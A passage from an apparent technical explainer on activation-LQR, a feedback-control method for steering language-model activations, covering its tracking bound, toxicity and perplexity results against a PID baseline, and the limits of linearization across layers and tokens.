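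The tracking test is more direct. Suppose z is meant to follow a reference path through the layers, and δ is its distance from that path. Skifstad and colleagues proved a bound on δ that adds up three things: what is left of the initial deviation, the mismatch between the reference path and the model's real computation, and the remainder of each layer's linearization. In a simplified version with the same numbers at every layer, the bound on the next deviation is

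cδ + ε + (L/2)δ²,

where c is the share of a deviation that survives a layer under feedback, ε is the mismatch and L measures the curvature.

With c = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and L = 0.2, a deviation that starts at 4 is at most 3.7 after one layer, and the bound eventually settles near 0.21. If the deviation starts at 5, the bound rises to 5.1 after one layer and keeps growing. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the activation starts within about 4.8 of the reference path.

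On Gemma 2 2B, the measured error stayed within the bound at every layer in ten trials. This is a modest test, because Skifstad and colleagues had estimated L from similar trials. When they gave the model a Japanese prompt and had it follow a reference path for computer code, the bound became looser but tracking stayed stable. The theorem covers a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference path, whereas the steering rule responds only to the reading along v.

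### Toxicity under feedback

To test activation-LQR on toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues had models continue 1,000 prompts in each of five runs and used a classifier to count toxic continuations. They also tested a PID controller that tracks the same target in real time but uses no Jacobians, so comparing the two shows what the linear model of the layers contributes. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, and very high values usually mean the text is incoherent.

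| Model | Toxic, unsteered (%) | Toxic, PID with same target (%) | Toxic, activation-LQR (%) | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, PID with same target | Perplexity, activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 8.9 | 192.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
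| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.64 | 2.32 | 1.12 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

Activation-LQR cut toxicity by a factor of 5 on the largest model and 110 on the smallest. The factor of 110 is very imprecise because it is based on two toxic continuations out of 5,000. The method worked on all eight models tested. Perplexity usually rose moderately, but on Qwen 2.5 3B it rose from 9 to 22.

It is less clear how much the Jacobians help. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, the PID controller reduced toxicity more at low settings of the target. At high settings, its text broke down on most models, while activation-LQR's mostly did not. But the two methods reach the same toxicity at different settings. On Gemma 2 2B, the PID controller at its best usable setting left 0.4% of the text toxic, with 58% of word pairs distinct. Activation-LQR at its highest setting left 1.0% toxic, with 56% distinct. On Qwen 2.5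 14B, both methods reached zero toxicity, and activation-LQR kept the text more varied.

Steering for truthfulness had a clearer drawback. On Qwen 2.5 32B, activation-LQR raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55 to 85, but accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 83% to 75%.

### From one layer to a whole text

A system can be linear near almost every point and still behave nonlinearly over many steps. For example, suppose a rule doubles x if it is below 0.5 and otherwise replaces it with 2 − 2x. The slope is always 2 or −2, and the score that Skifstad and colleagues use for Jacobians treats these as identical. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6 and then alternates between 0.8 and 0.4. Starting from 0.3001, it gives almost the same numbers for several steps, but the difference doubles each time. After 11 steps, the values are 0.4 and about 0.605. A linearization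 along the first path is exact up to this point, but the two values are now on opposite sides of 0.5, where the slopes have opposite signs. The linearization therefore gives 1.21 for the next value on the second path, while the true value is 0.79.

Feedback can work on such a system even when long-range prediction fails, because the controller measures the state again at every step and corrects small errors before they grow. The linear model only has to be accurate near the reference path and for the next few steps. A linear controller can therefore work well on a very nonlinear system, so its success does not show that the system is linear.

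Text generation adds another source of nonlinearity. After the last layer, the model selects a single token and processes it as part of the next input. Suppose it always takes the highest-scoring token, and the top two tokens score 2.0 and 1.9. Raising the lower score by 0.05 doesn't change the choice, but raising it by 0.15 does, and all the later text may then be different. Skifstad and colleagues leave this loop out when they calculate the matrices, and apply the same linear rule afresh at each token.

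The effect appeared when they steered Llama 3 8B towards football and churches at once, raising both targets in equal steps. The share of stories that mentioned football rose from 14% to 61%, 81%, 88% and then 90%, and the share that mentioned churches rose from 2% to 18%, 27%, 47% and then 62%. Each push was a linear function of the activation, but neither share rose in proportion to its target.
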